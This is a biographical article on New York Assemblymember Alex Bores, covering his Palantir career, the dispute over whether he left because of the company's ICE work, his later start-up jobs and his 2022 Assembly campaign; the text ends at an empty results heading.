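# Alex Bores: his path from Palantir to the New York State Assembly

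## Education, first jobs and work at Palantir

Alex Bores is a Democratic politician who has represented District 73 in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, since January 2023. The district covers parts of Manhattan's East Side: the Upper East Side, Midtown East, Turtle Bay, Sutton Place and Murray Hill. Outside New York, he is known mostly for legislation on artificial intelligence, above all the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), a December 2025 state law that sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. His Assembly term ends on January 1, 2027. Gioino (2026) reported in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* that Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit in September called Who Decides,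 which aims to bring together the AI advocacy groups that Democrats already trust. It had raised $10 million by then.

Before entering politics, Bores worked in technology, including more than four years at Palantir, a US company whose software lets agencies and firms combine and search large sets of data. Its co-founders include Peter Thiel and Alex Karp. Bores left in 2019 and says he did so because of the company's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that investigates cross-border crime and carries out deportations. His critics question that account. Less is publicly known about his daily work at Palantir, or how he came to work there with a degree in labor relations.

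### Cornell and the first jobs

Bores attended public schools in Manhattan, finishing at Hunter College High School. From 2008 to 2009 he was a constituent services representative for Jessica Lappin, then a member of the New York City Council. People in that job take residents' problems to city agencies. Saltonstall (2026), in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS*, counts this as the start of his professional career, though he turned 18 while in the job and had not yet started college.

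In an interview for The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), Alex Bores traced his politics to second grade, when Disney locked out his father's union in a dispute over health care and his father took him to the picket line. That experience led him to Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* (2025). He graduated with honors in 2013. He has said the school taught him economic theory, collective bargaining and how to run a successful campaign.

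He got practice at the last of these in his freshman year, with Cornell Students Against Sweatshops. The group campaigned against Nike, which sponsored the university's athletic teams. Some 1,800 workers in Honduras had lost their jobs without the severance pay required by law, and the students argued that Cornell's code of conduct made Nike responsible for its subcontractors' conduct. They made one clear demand, held teach-ins and stunts, including a "working out for workers' rights" session on the quad to 1980s music, and then moved on to actions that the administration could not ignore. Cornell decided to end its Nike contracts. Bores remembers Nike agreeing about three weeks later to pay the workers everything they were owed and to provide job training and a year of health care. The Cornell Daily Sun reports that Nike paid $1.5 million in 2010 and that other universities had also cancelled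 contracts.

Cornell students also elected him to the university's board of trustees. He told the Sun that watching the chief executives and foundation presidents on the board work through problems was "better than any MBA."

He wanted to be a lawyer then, but every lawyer he asked advised against it, or at least told him to take time off first. So in 2013 he joined Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that prepares expert witnesses for trials involving economics. He spent about a year there building economic models among lawyers, and found that he enjoyed the modeling and the data. When Palantir hired him in November 2014, his professional experience with data came from that job.

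Bores also earned a master's in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology, specializing in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores* dates the degree to 2020, the year after he left Palantir. In his interview, Klein mentioned the Cornell and computer science degrees together and then asked how Bores had ended up at Palantir, which could give the impression that he earned both before joining the company.

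It is less clear when he began the master's and how he fitted it in. Ballotpedia gives only the year of the degree, while the New York State Assembly's *Biography* and NewDEAL's *Alex Bores*, a profile from a network of state and local politicians, give no date. But he held one job after another from 2013 until his election and lived in New York for nearly all of that time, and Georgia Tech is in Atlanta. He therefore most likely studied part-time and remotely, and he may well have started while he was still at Palantir.

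### What Palantir sells

Large organizations usually keep their records in many separate systems. A health fraud investigator, for example, might have insurance claims in one database, pharmacy licenses in another and bank transfers in a third, with the same person's name spelled differently in each. Palantir sells software for joining such records, along with the services of people who know how to join them.

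Joining the data depends on what Palantir calls an ontology, a template that defines the kinds of things in the data (people, payments, pharmacies), the properties each kind has, and how one can link to another. Once the client's records fit the template, an analyst can start from a person and follow the links without needing to know which system each fact came from. In a technical overview of its software, Palantir describes a search that runs across every connected source at once and a separate database that logs each change users make, so analysts can review an investigation's history.

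Bores told Klein that the hard part of the work was organizing the data, and that engineers went to the client's site and made many of the connections by hand. He also said that Palantir in those years was "aggressively anti-A.I." Its people regarded AI as a marketing label for analysis that could begin only after someone had done the real work of integrating the data. His several years at Palantir showed him how government agencies hold and use data, but by his own account they gave him no experience with the kind of AI he later set out to regulate.

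The obvious worry about a company like Palantir is that it might pool what different agencies know about the same people. When the local news site East Side Feed asked Bores about overreach in 2022, for *One-time Exec at Controversial Tech Giant Enters Dem Assembly Race*, he replied that none of the work he knew of combined data across customers, and that his teams used data each agency already had access to. His answer covers his own projects but not the rest of the company, and he did not claim otherwise.

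Bores joined Palantir in 2014, under President Obama, because he saw it as a way to make government more capable while protecting privacy and civil liberties. He recalls that Karp's pitch to recruits was that fascism grows when governments fail their citizens, and that better systems could prevent that failure.

### From data scientist to US government lead

Palantir hired Bores as a data scientist in November 2014, and he left in March 2019, after four years and four months, which the press often rounds up to five years. By then he was one of a handful of people in charge of the company's work for the federal government, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*. Between those two jobs he was a project lead and then an enterprise lead. The dates of these middle roles are unclear, but he told Klein that he was already running the Justice Department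 project when Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama in January 2017. East Side Feed reported that he was US government lead for his last two years and focused on strategic partnerships, which would put that promotion around spring 2017.

Bores worked on what he calls the federal civilian side, meaning agencies outside the military and intelligence services. In the senior job, he says, he also worked with other companies to get government agencies better prices for services. So his work had largely shifted from analyzing data himself toward managing people and contracts.

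Nearly everything public about the individual projects comes from Bores, usually in a sentence or less. Reporters have attributed these descriptions to him, and their coverage includes no accounts from the client agencies. His descriptions are plausible and mostly consistent, but they include few details of what he personally did.

Bores has said more about the Justice Department than about any other client. Under Loretta Lynch, Obama's last attorney general, he led work that he describes as holding the big banks accountable for their part in the Great Recession. He did not name a bank or a case to either Klein or East Side Feed. He said that by early 2017 the work was probably ending anyway, and the new leadership had no interest in continuing it. The contract covered three types of case, and both sides had to agree on each, so he met the new officials to ask what they wanted. They asked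 for opioids and violent crime, and he accepted both. He says he refused their third request, civil immigration, a refusal that matters to the dispute over his departure.

The opioid work targeted "pill mills," businesses that hand out addictive painkillers with little or no medical reason. Bores says he helped the department stop them from distributing the drugs, and the investigations focused on pharmacies. He has also listed work on fraud against Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, among his Palantir projects, without saying which agency it was for.

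Bores's biographies disagree about how many Manhattan district attorneys he assisted in work on violent crime. His New York State Assembly biography says he assisted the Justice Department and "two Manhattan District attorneys" with crimes in New York City, while NewDEAL's says there were three district attorneys. Both numbers are odd because Cyrus Vance Jr. was Manhattan's only district attorney from 2010 through 2021, which covers all of Bores's time at Palantir. Perhaps the biographies count assistant prosecutors, or contacts from some other period. In his 2022 answers to Ballotpedia's candidate survey, Bores mentioned only the Justice Department.

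Bores's accounts of his work for Veterans Affairs, the department that runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, also differ slightly. In 2022 he told East Side Feed that the project was about getting better supplies to those hospitals. In 2026 he told Klein that it was about staffing them better. One contract could easily have covered both, and he didn't report a result in either account.

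Before Covid-19, Palantir and another contractor monitored epidemics for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Bores says he arranged the partnership between the two companies. He did his pandemic relief work at a later employer.

In his 2022 campaign video, Bores described his cyber defense project by saying that a foreign government had compromised millions of security clearances, "including mine," and that he then "jumped in and built software" to help the U.S. government defend itself. East Side Feed identified the country as China. He was evidently referring to the theft of background-check files from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, which came to light in 2015. He did not name the client, but by saying he built software, he claimed a more hands-on role than he did for any of the other projects.

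### The patents

Two US patents provide evidence of Bores's technical work beyond his own account. Patent Leaderboard's *Alexander Bores* lists both under his name, with Palantir as the owner: number 11,210,349, granted in December 2021, and number 11,636,162, granted in April 2023. They have the same title and the same 17 inventors. The second is a continuation of the first, meaning a later application that reuses the original description to claim further versions of the same invention. It is therefore fairer to count them as one invention. Palantir filed the original application on August 2, 2018, about seven months before Bores left.

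The invention is a system for searching very large collections of documents. *Multi-database document search system architecture* (Schwartz, Bores and colleagues, 2022) describes how search time grows with the size of the collection. Its example is a computer that takes one second to search a thousand documents. At that rate, searching a hundred million would take nearly 28 hours. The usual remedy is an index, like the one at the back of a book, but users keep tagging and editing the documents, so the index goes out of date, and rebuilding it after every edit is also slow.

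Their solution uses two databases. The system turns the documents into objects and links according to an ontology, stores these in the main database and builds an index over them. Any change that a user makes afterward goes into a second, much smaller database. When someone opens a document, the system looks up the linked objects in the index and then checks the second database for anything newer. Both steps are quick, so users get up-to-date results without waiting for a full search or a rebuild of the index. From time to time, the system writes the accumulated changes into the main database and rebuilds the index.

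Schwartz and colleagues mention reviewers tagging documents "as responsive," lawyers' term for material that falls within a legal request. A tool like this would suit a large investigation of the kind Bores describes at the Justice Department, but that use is a guess. With 17 inventors listed, it is also unclear how much of the design was his.

### Engineer or data scientist?

Bores told voters "I'm an engineer" in the 2022 Ballotpedia survey, and the Assembly, NewDEAL and many reporters also call him an engineer. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) calls him a "former computer engineer." Others use his first Palantir title, data scientist, as in the headline *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026).

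"Data scientist" is the safer label for the start of his time at Palantir, since he was hired as one. It fits the later years badly, though Saltonstall applies it to all five. "Engineer" was not one of his four titles, and he did not yet have the computing degree that readers might assume from it. It still describes some of his work reasonably well, since he is a named inventor on a software patent and says he wrote the code that put the Roosevelt Island tram's schedule on online maps. But voters would not learn from either label that he was running government accounts by 2019.

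## Why he left Palantir: his account and his critics'

Since his first campaign, in 2022, Bores has told voters that he quit Palantir because it kept supplying software to ICE without barring its use for deportations. He also says he never worked on that software. His opponents have attacked both statements. They have produced little evidence that he worked for ICE, but they have a stronger case about how long he stayed, and his own account of the timing has gaps.

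### ICE and its Palantir software

ICE has two main divisions. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates cross-border crimes, such as drug smuggling and human trafficking. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) quotes ICE's website, which describes HSI's work as "combating criminal organizations" and ERO's as "the arrest and removal of aliens."

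404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reproduces an internal page in which Palantir dates its work with ICE to the fall of 2010, four years before it hired Bores. ICE's HSI agents came to use two Palantir systems, FALCON to analyze data on cross-border crime and Investigative Case Management (ICM) to look people up and build cases against them. The Intercept's *Palantir Provides the Engine for Donald Trump’s Deportation Machine* (2017) reported that ICE awarded Palantir a $41 million contract for ICM in 2014. That contract ran until September 25, 2019, according to Washington Technology's *ICE extends Palantir's case management contract* (2019). If it lasted five years, it began about two months before Bores joined.

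An agent could search ICM once for an address and find matching people, financial records and border crossings. The system could also show someone's schooling, relatives, phone records, immigration history and workplace. ICE wanted at least 10,000 people to be able to use it at once.

In its 2014 planning documents, ICE presented ICM as a tool for HSI and did not mention ERO. But in June 2016, while Obama was still president, ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, disclosed that ERO officers were also consulting ICM, including for civil cases, which can end in deportation without any criminal charge. Bores said on The Ezra Klein Show that the Trump administration tried to get ERO access to the software after taking office in 2017, but ERO already had access at least seven months before Trump took office. The change Bores objected to was less sudden than he describes,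 though he may not have known this because he was never cleared to see the project.

HSI also made immigration arrests of its own. In the year starting October 2017, ICE's workplace raids led to 1,525 civil arrests, up from 172 the year before, according to WNYC's *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace*. Former HSI agents told the station that Palantir's software significantly helped workplace investigations. So Palantir could have worked only for HSI and still have contributed to deportations. The safeguard Bores describes, a ban on using the software for deportations, would have gone further than limiting the work to HSI.

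### From the first reports to the renewal

The Intercept revealed ERO's use of ICM on March 2, 2017. That month, dozens of demonstrators protested outside Peter Thiel's San Francisco home, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (2017). Bores became US government lead around the same time.

Palantir publicly defended itself by saying that its contract was with HSI. "We do not work for E.R.O.," a spokesperson told the New York Times. That was misleading at best. The Intercept's *Peter Thiel’s Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019) describes a joint operation, planned by ICE in May 2017, in which teams from both divisions targeted the relatives of children who had crossed the border alone. ICE recommended that agents record each child in ICM and told them to send cases against relatives through it. The teams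 made 443 arrests, 35 of them criminal. The documents came out in May 2019, after Bores had left, but the press had reported the 2016 disclosure about ERO two years earlier.

Employees were protesting too. *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019) reported that more than 200 of them signed a letter to Karp about the ICE work in 2018. Karp defended the contracts at a town hall meeting. A source cited by Pulse said he wanted to keep them because the company was committed to working with the US government.

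Bores left in March 2019. On August 19, ICE posted documents extending Palantir's work on ICM without competition for one year, with options for two more. That month, over 60 employees petitioned management to give the profits from its ICE work to charity. *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations* (Pressman, 2019) reports that in December a Palantir product manager was still answering critics by pointing to the HSI contract.

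The company gave up that defense in 2025. In an internal page published by 404 Media, Palantir told staff that it now had to support ERO as well as HSI, including by helping officers find people with final deportation orders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that ICE renewed ImmigrationOS, the new project, that September and that some employees had discussed whether Palantir should drop it if ICE broke the law. Many New Yorkers who saw ads about Bores and ICE in 2026 probably had this work in mind, but he had left Palantir six years before it began.

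### What Bores says

In 2022 Bores told East Side Feed, "I never did any of that work and I objected to it internally." He said he quit when Palantir's decision-makers chose to renew without safeguards he had recommended.

He gave a fuller version on The Ezra Klein Show in 2026. When Trump's appointees at the Justice Department asked for help with civil immigration in early 2017, he used the veto his contract gave him and told them, "We're not touching that." Employees then asked why the ICE contract couldn't similarly rule out deportations. He says executives eventually made clear they would renew it without such a limit, and he made plans to quit.

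Alyssa Cass, the spokesperson for his congressional campaign, told City & State that leaving also cost him money. She said he turned down stock options and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement, choosing "principle over career advancement and lucrative compensation."

If all this is right, Bores kept immigration work out of the one contract he controlled, argued for limits on another, and left when he lost the argument. His account is more credible because he gave its main points in 2022, years before the AI industry started spending against him. But he was already running in a Democratic primary by then and had good reason to distance himself from ICE.

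### What his critics say

Critics can make their best argument against Bores while accepting that he never worked on the ICE contract. He stayed at Palantir for two years after the press reported that deportation officers were using its software, and in that time he rose to help lead the company's federal business. Before he left, he had already arranged a job at Merlon, which sells anti-money-laundering software to banks. When City & State looked into how he had objected inside Palantir, he offered no details beyond conversations with colleagues.

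In early 2026, Kirsten John Foy, the president of the civil rights nonprofit Arc of Justice, made a broader criticism, arguing that New Yorkers could not reject ICE while sending people to Washington whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery that sustains it." Cass replied that Bores wants to abolish ICE and opposes mass deportation, which addresses Bores's current position but not Foy's objection to his career. Foy did not answer when City & State asked whether he was working with another candidate or political committee.

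Two years is a long time to stay at a company before resigning over its conduct. Bores can explain part of that time. He told Klein that he began interviewing "months and months" before he had an offer, which would probably put the start of his job search in 2018, the year of the employees' letter. He could also argue that he did more good by staying, since someone else might have accepted the Justice Department's request. Neither point fully answers the criticism, because he took on more responsibility at Palantir during the dispute.

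### Did he work on the ICE contract?

The bluntest version of the charge came from Think Big, a super PAC affiliated with Leading the Future, a larger super PAC that opposes state regulation of AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on a first attack ad in December 2025 and had recorded another $326,000 for a second by late January. The second ad accused Bores of earning a six-figure sum by "building and selling the tech for ICE" and of helping the agency carry out deportations. According to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, the narrator also says that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," and the ad shows an image of his LinkedIn page. Mailers called him an "expert in hypocrisy," according to Saltonstall.

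Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims false and defamatory, and also wrote to the television stations. Josh Vlasto, who works with both super PACs, responded by calling on Bores to disclose which agencies he had worked for, how much he had earned and whether ICE had used his products. Those are fair questions for a candidate, but Think Big had already presented the answers to viewers as fact, and Vlasto's reply to City & State did not name any ICE project that Bores had worked on.

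The patent from his time at Palantir is the nearest thing to a technical link. His campaign says Palantir used the patented document search system for the Justice Department, to read the big banks' "loan tapes" (files that list the details of individual loans), and not for ICE. This fits his account of the bank investigations. But Palantir owns the patent and could have used the same design elsewhere, including in Gotham, the general-purpose platform on which it ran ICM. Palantir's engineers could check this in the code's history. Even if they found some of his design in ICM, calling it "Bores' tech" would be an exaggeration, because the patent lists 17 inventors.

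His job title also leaves some doubt about whether he worked on the ICE project. Bores says he worked on the federal civilian side, but ICE is a civilian agency. Palantir's staffing records and its list of people cleared for the project would show whether he had any part in it. ICE's contract files might too, if they name the contractor's staff. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained some of ICE's records on its Palantir databases through a lawsuit it filed in 2017. The best witnesses would be the people who ran the project at Palantir and at HSI.

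Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company that they saw the ads against Bores as opportunistic, according to Briefly's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Some thought the ads misrepresented his record, and others said that Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left. Several attributed the campaign to tech industry politics. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is reportedly a major donor to Leading the Future, though Vlasto says his money went to its Republican affiliate, not Think Big. The ads could be accurate whatever the donors' motives, but those motives make it hard to believe that concern about ICE was behind the ads.

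Palantir employees also gave Bores $15,200 on the first day of his congressional campaign in October 2025, which he put at just over 1% of the day's total. By about March 2026, Transformer's *Palantir* listed 24 employee contributions to him totaling $32,650, roughly 90% of what the company's staff had given to federal candidates. He had also taken donations from current and former employees in his Assembly campaigns. The money suggests he is still well liked at Palantir, but it is poor evidence about why he left, and some voters may find it odd that he accepts it.

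On the evidence so far, Bores is probably telling the truth about staying off the ICE contract. The ad's central claim looks false.

### Did he quit over the renewal?

Bores left five months before ICE renewed the ICM contract, so he can't have been reacting to the renewal itself. But Palantir could have decided to seek the renewal long before ICE signed it, and in 2022 Bores spoke of Palantir's decision.

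His later accounts differ on how firm that decision was. Cass told City & State that he had thought the renewal likely, while on Klein's show he said executives had made their intentions clear. ICE had not committed. In May 2019, two months after he left, it was still asking whether any other company could support the system. Even so, Washington Technology called the extension "no surprise," and someone in Bores's job could well have expected it.

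He may also have been thinking of FALCON, which ICE bought under a separate contract. On November 9, 2018, while Bores was still at Palantir, ICE gave notice of a planned contract for FALCON's maintenance and possible enhancements (SAM Daily, *FALCON Operations and Maintenance Support Services and Optional Enhancements*, 2018). Axios' *Report blasts Palantir for ICE work, Trump ties* (2019) put the FALCON deal at $42 million and said it would be eligible for renewal from November 2019, which would fit a first one-year term starting in late 2018. *Peter Thiel's Palantir helped* (2019), a news story reposted on a blog, dates a renewal to December 2018 but appears to confuse the FALCON and ICM contracts.

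If he meant that renewal, his timeline works well, since he left about three months after it. But this is a guess, and it fits awkwardly with Cass's answer, which was about the August renewal. Bores told Fast Company, as quoted in Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*, that he quit "over the ICE contract," a simpler claim that is easier to defend. To support the stronger claim, he would need a message or meeting from before March 2019 in which executives told staff that they would renew without limits. A recording of Karp's town hall, or accounts from people who were there, might be enough.

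### What did he do inside the company?

The most concrete action he describes is refusing the Justice Department's request. The contract and its amendments would show which three types of cases the two sides settled on, and the officials at the meeting could say who turned down immigration. If confirmed, the refusal would be good evidence that he disliked immigration work in early 2017, but not that he fought the ICE contract, which belonged to a different department and a different Palantir team.

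The public mostly has his word for that. He told Klein that several current employees had confirmed hearing him speak up about ICE. Their accounts would support the claim that he objected, but in 2022 he spoke of "safeguards that I was recommending," which suggests something more formal than complaining to colleagues. An email or memo to someone with power over the contract would settle whether he made such recommendations. The signatures on the 2018 letter to Karp would show whether he joined the largest known staff protest of his time at Palantir.

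### What did leaving cost him?

Palantir's shares did not trade publicly until 2020, so in 2019 nobody could be sure what options would be worth. They could have become very valuable, as Michigan Public (2025) put the company's market value at nearly $300 billion in May 2025. But Cass gave City & State no figure for the options, and "an offer" could mean a special package to keep him, a routine grant that anyone would lose by leaving, or something Palantir would give him only if he signed the NDA. The offer letter would show which. His financial disclosures as an Assembly member should also show whether he kept any Palantir stock he already had.

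The NDA claim is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Michigan Public reported that Palantir asks most departing employees to sign a separate non-disparagement agreement, which bars them from criticizing the company, and that few criticize it publicly afterward. Bores has criticized it publicly many times since 2022, so he may well have refused to sign that agreement too. His separation papers would show what Palantir asked him to sign and what he refused.

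Bores had a job waiting at Merlon when he left Palantir, so he gave up less than his campaign suggests, though most people who leave a job on principle still need to earn a living.

### The Bloomberg report

Laura Nahmias's article about Bores's departure, *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (Bloomberg Law, February 13, 2026), opens with his statement that he quit over moral objections to Palantir's work for ICE. On The Ezra Klein Show, Klein asked Bores about two of the article's claims. One was that human resources had warned him about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker, and Klein recalled the warning coming five days before Bores left. The other was that in his exit interview he cited burnout and too much travel as his reasons for leaving.

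Bores denied that there had been a sexual harassment claim against him or that he left because of one. He said he had repeated a story from work about a paper goods manufacturer's presentation on how people use tissues, and that someone who disliked it went to human resources. Human resources spoke to him once and dropped the matter, he said, with no letter, file or discipline. He said that when he asked to see the notes from his exit interview, the reporter told him she did not have them and was relying on what Palantir executives had told her. He also said Palantir emailed and called him a year later, "begging me to come back."

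Burnout and an objection to ICE could both have been reasons Bores left, and people often give the less awkward reason in an exit interview. The timing of his job search matters more. If he was interviewing elsewhere months before he left, a complaint in his last days can't have started the search. Dated emails with Merlon would prove that he was. Palantir could produce his personnel file and the exit interview notes, and the invitation to return should be in Bores's inbox.

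## Later technology jobs and the 2022 election

Between leaving Palantir in 2019 and running for the Assembly in 2022, Bores worked at two start-ups. He was on the business side of Merlon Intelligence, which used AI to help banks find money laundering. At Promise, he worked on relief and payment plans for people behind on their bills. His campaign often said this work had kept the heat and water on for 50,000 households.

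### Merlon

Banks have to watch for money laundering, the practice of passing off the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. They usually start with fixed rules that flag, for example, a run of cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. An analyst then investigates each alert, and most are false alarms. Hans Morris, a former Citigroup executive who later invested in Merlon, told American Banker that an expensive new system at Citigroup had mainly produced more false alarms. When he asked how many terrorists the bank was now detecting, he learned the number had barely changed.

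Banks also have to search the news for stories that link their customers to wrongdoing. A keyword search for a common name returns stories about other people and irrelevant stories about the customer. Merlon's software looked for stories that tied the customer to a risk such as fraud or tax evasion, and translated those in foreign languages. It put the most serious results first and highlighted the customer's name and the risk in different colors. It also ranked the alerts from a bank's existing rules.

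Ranking alerts risks putting a real case at the bottom of the list. Bradford Cross, Merlon's founder, told American Banker that you could "demonstrably prove" this wasn't happening. That seems too strong. A bank can have analysts review a sample of the low-ranked alerts, but a sample can't prove that no real case was missed.

Merlon Intelligence (2017) announced its first product and $7.65 million in seed funding two years before Bores arrived. A copy of his Wikipedia article, which is weak evidence, lists him as head of commercial and acting general manager from 2019 to 2020. If those titles are right, he probably handled sales and, for a time, ran the business, rather than building the software. Merlon's whole product was machine learning, unlike Palantir's when he worked there, and the job probably overlapped with his master's.

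The company seems to have continued without him. An undated press release on PlanetCompliance names Manu Chadha as the new chief executive and advertises monthly subscriptions to a service that analyzes more than 350 million news articles in 15 languages. A later version combines several articles into an AI-written summary of each risk, according to Built In NYC's *Merlon Intelligence*. Craft's company directory page, *Merlon Intelligence*, lists the firm as private and active, with $7.7 million in total funding. That is roughly the amount of the 2017 seed round, so Merlon may never have raised much more.

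### Promise

Bores joined Promise in 2020. The company began with a different purpose. In *Candidate Answers to JOLDC*, a questionnaire from Manhattan's Jim Owles Liberal Democratic Club, he wrote that it was "explicitly founded to decarcerate," or reduce the number of people in jail or prison. He added that he had helped people end their parole as part of his job.

By the time he ran for office, Bores mostly described Promise's work on unpaid bills. The company works with utilities and governments to offer interest-free installments to customers who can't pay overdue bills, such as water bills, all at once and could lose service. It also helps agencies get relief money to eligible households. Bores started as head of customer success and data; in software companies, customer success means helping clients get results from what they have bought. East Side Feed reported in March 2022 that he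 had become president of the transportation and tax practice. He left that spring, and in Voters For Animal Rights' *2022 New York State Senate & Assembly Election Questionnaire* (2022) he gave his occupation as "Engineer. Now a full-time candidate."

Promise has grown a great deal since. In a description attached to a July news release from the Atlanta Department of Watershed Management (2026), it calls itself an AI company and says it has reached more than 5 million households, with programs in over 20 states. In 2022, Bores presented Promise to voters as a way of getting relief to families and did not call it an AI company.

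### The claim about 50,000 households

Before he publicly launched his campaign, Bores told the Jim Owles club that he had worked with four states in the past year to keep the water and heat on for 50,000 families. East Side Feed quoted him as saying 50,000 people, which would be far fewer households. In his Ballotpedia survey, he wrote "over 50,000 families" and described the help instead as "direct COVID-19 relief."

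Other organizations then repeated the claim. Run for Something, which supports young progressive candidates, used the 50,000 figure when it endorsed him in 2022. NewDEAL and Run for Something's 2024 endorsement both credit him with software for local governments' relief programs, although he had earlier spoken of four states. These versions could describe the same work, since states often pay for relief that cities and utilities distribute. None of them names the states or explains how the families were counted.

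No independent source appears to support the figure of 50,000. The *Voters Guide* (2022) from Citizens Union, a good-government group that interviewed Bores, mentions that he helped with software for local Covid aid programs but gives no total. Promise lists a June 2021 case study by the US Water Alliance about Louisville's assistance programs, which suggests that the company was doing this kind of work at the time. That doesn't confirm the figure or show how much Bores contributed to the result.

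The figure is plausible for a company that now claims a hundred times as many households. It is probably a total for the programs he worked on, and the relief money presumably came from governments. Program reports from the four states would confirm or correct it, but until someone produces them, the figure should be attributed to Bores.

### Volunteer and party work

Bores also founded Foresight Partners, a nonprofit that trained political campaigns in cybersecurity. He said foreign interference in the 2016 elections had prompted it. In 2022, Citizens Union listed him as cofounder and president of Foresight Partners. It is unclear how many campaigns the nonprofit trained, so its effect is hard to judge.

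Bores helped add the Roosevelt Island tram, a cable car between Manhattan and a small island in the East River, to Google Maps. He used to live on the island, and a friend who was coming to visit saw no tram in the Google Maps directions and assumed it wasn't running. Roosevelt Islander's *Roosevelt Island Tram And Red Bus Now On Google Maps* (2022) recounts that Bores worked with Assembly Member Rebecca Seawright and the state corporation that runs the island to get an accurate schedule. He then put the schedules for the tram and the island's free red buses into the format that online maps use. Kim Moscaritolo, another local Democrat, had helped start the project.

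The tram and buses appeared on Google Maps as a test in January 2022. By March 26 they were on Google, Apple and Bing maps, and Bores took a celebratory ride with three elected officials, according to Roosevelt Islander (2022). For one trip to a Manhattan supermarket, Google showed 13 minutes by tram instead of 19 by subway. The maps showed the planned timetable and could not track the cabins in real time.

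In his Ballotpedia survey, Bores said he "wrote the code" for this, which may make it sound harder than it was. His team used free software from a federally funded program, designed to help small transit agencies produce this kind of file, so some of the work was probably closer to data entry than programming. But nobody had made one for the tram before, although it had been running for 45 years and carried about 6,000 people a day.

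Bores did the tram project while he was a Democratic district leader, an unpaid party office. Democratic voters in all or part of an Assembly district elect their leaders, who help recruit poll workers, vote on who runs the county party and have some influence over its choice of judges. District leaders have no vote on laws or public spending, but they get to know local officials and club members, which is useful if they plan to run for another office. Bores shared the job with Moscaritolo in District 76, next to the district where he would run for Assembly, and both belonged to the Four Freedoms Democratic Club.

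### An open seat

Dan Quart, who had represented District 73 since 2011, announced in December 2021 that he would not run again. Bores launched his campaign in the first week of March 2022, having already raised more than $50,000. Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He's Tackled Tech* (2022) reports that by mid-March he had over $83,000 for the primary, the highest total any candidate had declared, excluding personal loans. Ballotpedia lists his contributions for the whole 2022 race as $351,175.

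Four other Democrats were on the primary ballot:

- Adam Roberts was a member of the Democratic state committee from District 76.
- Russell Squire was a lawyer, a district leader and the chair of Community Board 8, which advises the city on local matters.
- Kellie Leeson helped lead Empire State Indivisible, a progressive group, and had worked for the International Rescue Committee.
- May Malik, a former deputy commissioner in the Mayor's Office of Immigrant Affairs, left the race too late to come off the ballot.

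A week before the vote, City & State New York (2022) called Squire the establishment choice and described Leeson, Bores and Roberts as progressives. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party with its own line on New York ballots, supported Leeson. Our Town's *Kellie Leeson Endorsed by Three NYS Legislators* reported that she also had the Jim Owles club's support, although Bores had given 61 answers to its questions.

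Bores did better with unions. According to Our Town's *Alex Bores Welcomes Endorsement From Former Assembly Member* (2022), he had four labor endorsements by early May, more than any rival, including one from the United Federation of Teachers, which represents the city's public school teachers. His own club also backed him, as did 314 Action, which supports candidates with scientific backgrounds.

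### His platform and the computer science pitch

Bores ran as a fairly conventional Manhattan progressive. He told the Jim Owles club that his top three issues were climate change, tenants' rights and public schools. He promised to cosponsor bills for single-payer health care and against evictions without good cause, and said he would refuse money from the real estate industry and police unions. He also wanted to spend more on the subway signals that show where trains are, so that more trains could run.

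Public safety was missing from that top three. By May it was his "primary focus," according to PoliticsNY's *Meet the Candidates 2022* (2022), and in June he was reminding voters that his grandfather had been a police officer. He may have been responding to Squire, who also made safety a priority, or to what people told him at their doors. His position may not have changed, since he still wanted money for mental health and homeless services alongside traditional policing. But members of a liberal club and viewers of a local interview would have formed different ideas of what he cared about most.

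His background in technology set him apart. He argued that at least one person in Albany, the state capital, should know how technology works. Our Town reported that he would be "the only Democrat with a degree in computer science" if elected, but did not specify whether it meant in the Assembly or more widely. In the Ballotpedia survey, he said he would be the first Democrat in Albany with such a degree. NewDEAL later broadened the claim to the first Democrat elected in New York "at any level."

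The Albany version could well be true, though checking it would mean looking up the education of every Democrat who has served there since universities began offering the degree. The NewDEAL version also covers city councils, town boards and every other elected office in the state, so it is hard to see how anyone could verify it. When Bores ran for Congress, he told the Jim Owles Liberal Democratic Club that he would be the second Democrat in Congress with the degree, a smaller claim that is easier to check.

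AI played almost no part in the 2022 campaign. Bores did not mention it in his answers to the Jim Owles club or Ballotpedia, although he had studied machine learning and worked at Merlon. The technology law he talked about was a digital privacy act like those in California and Virginia. He told East Side Feed that companies should tell customers how they share data and let them delete it when they leave a service. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the general election, so few voters would have asked Assembly candidates about AI.

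### The results

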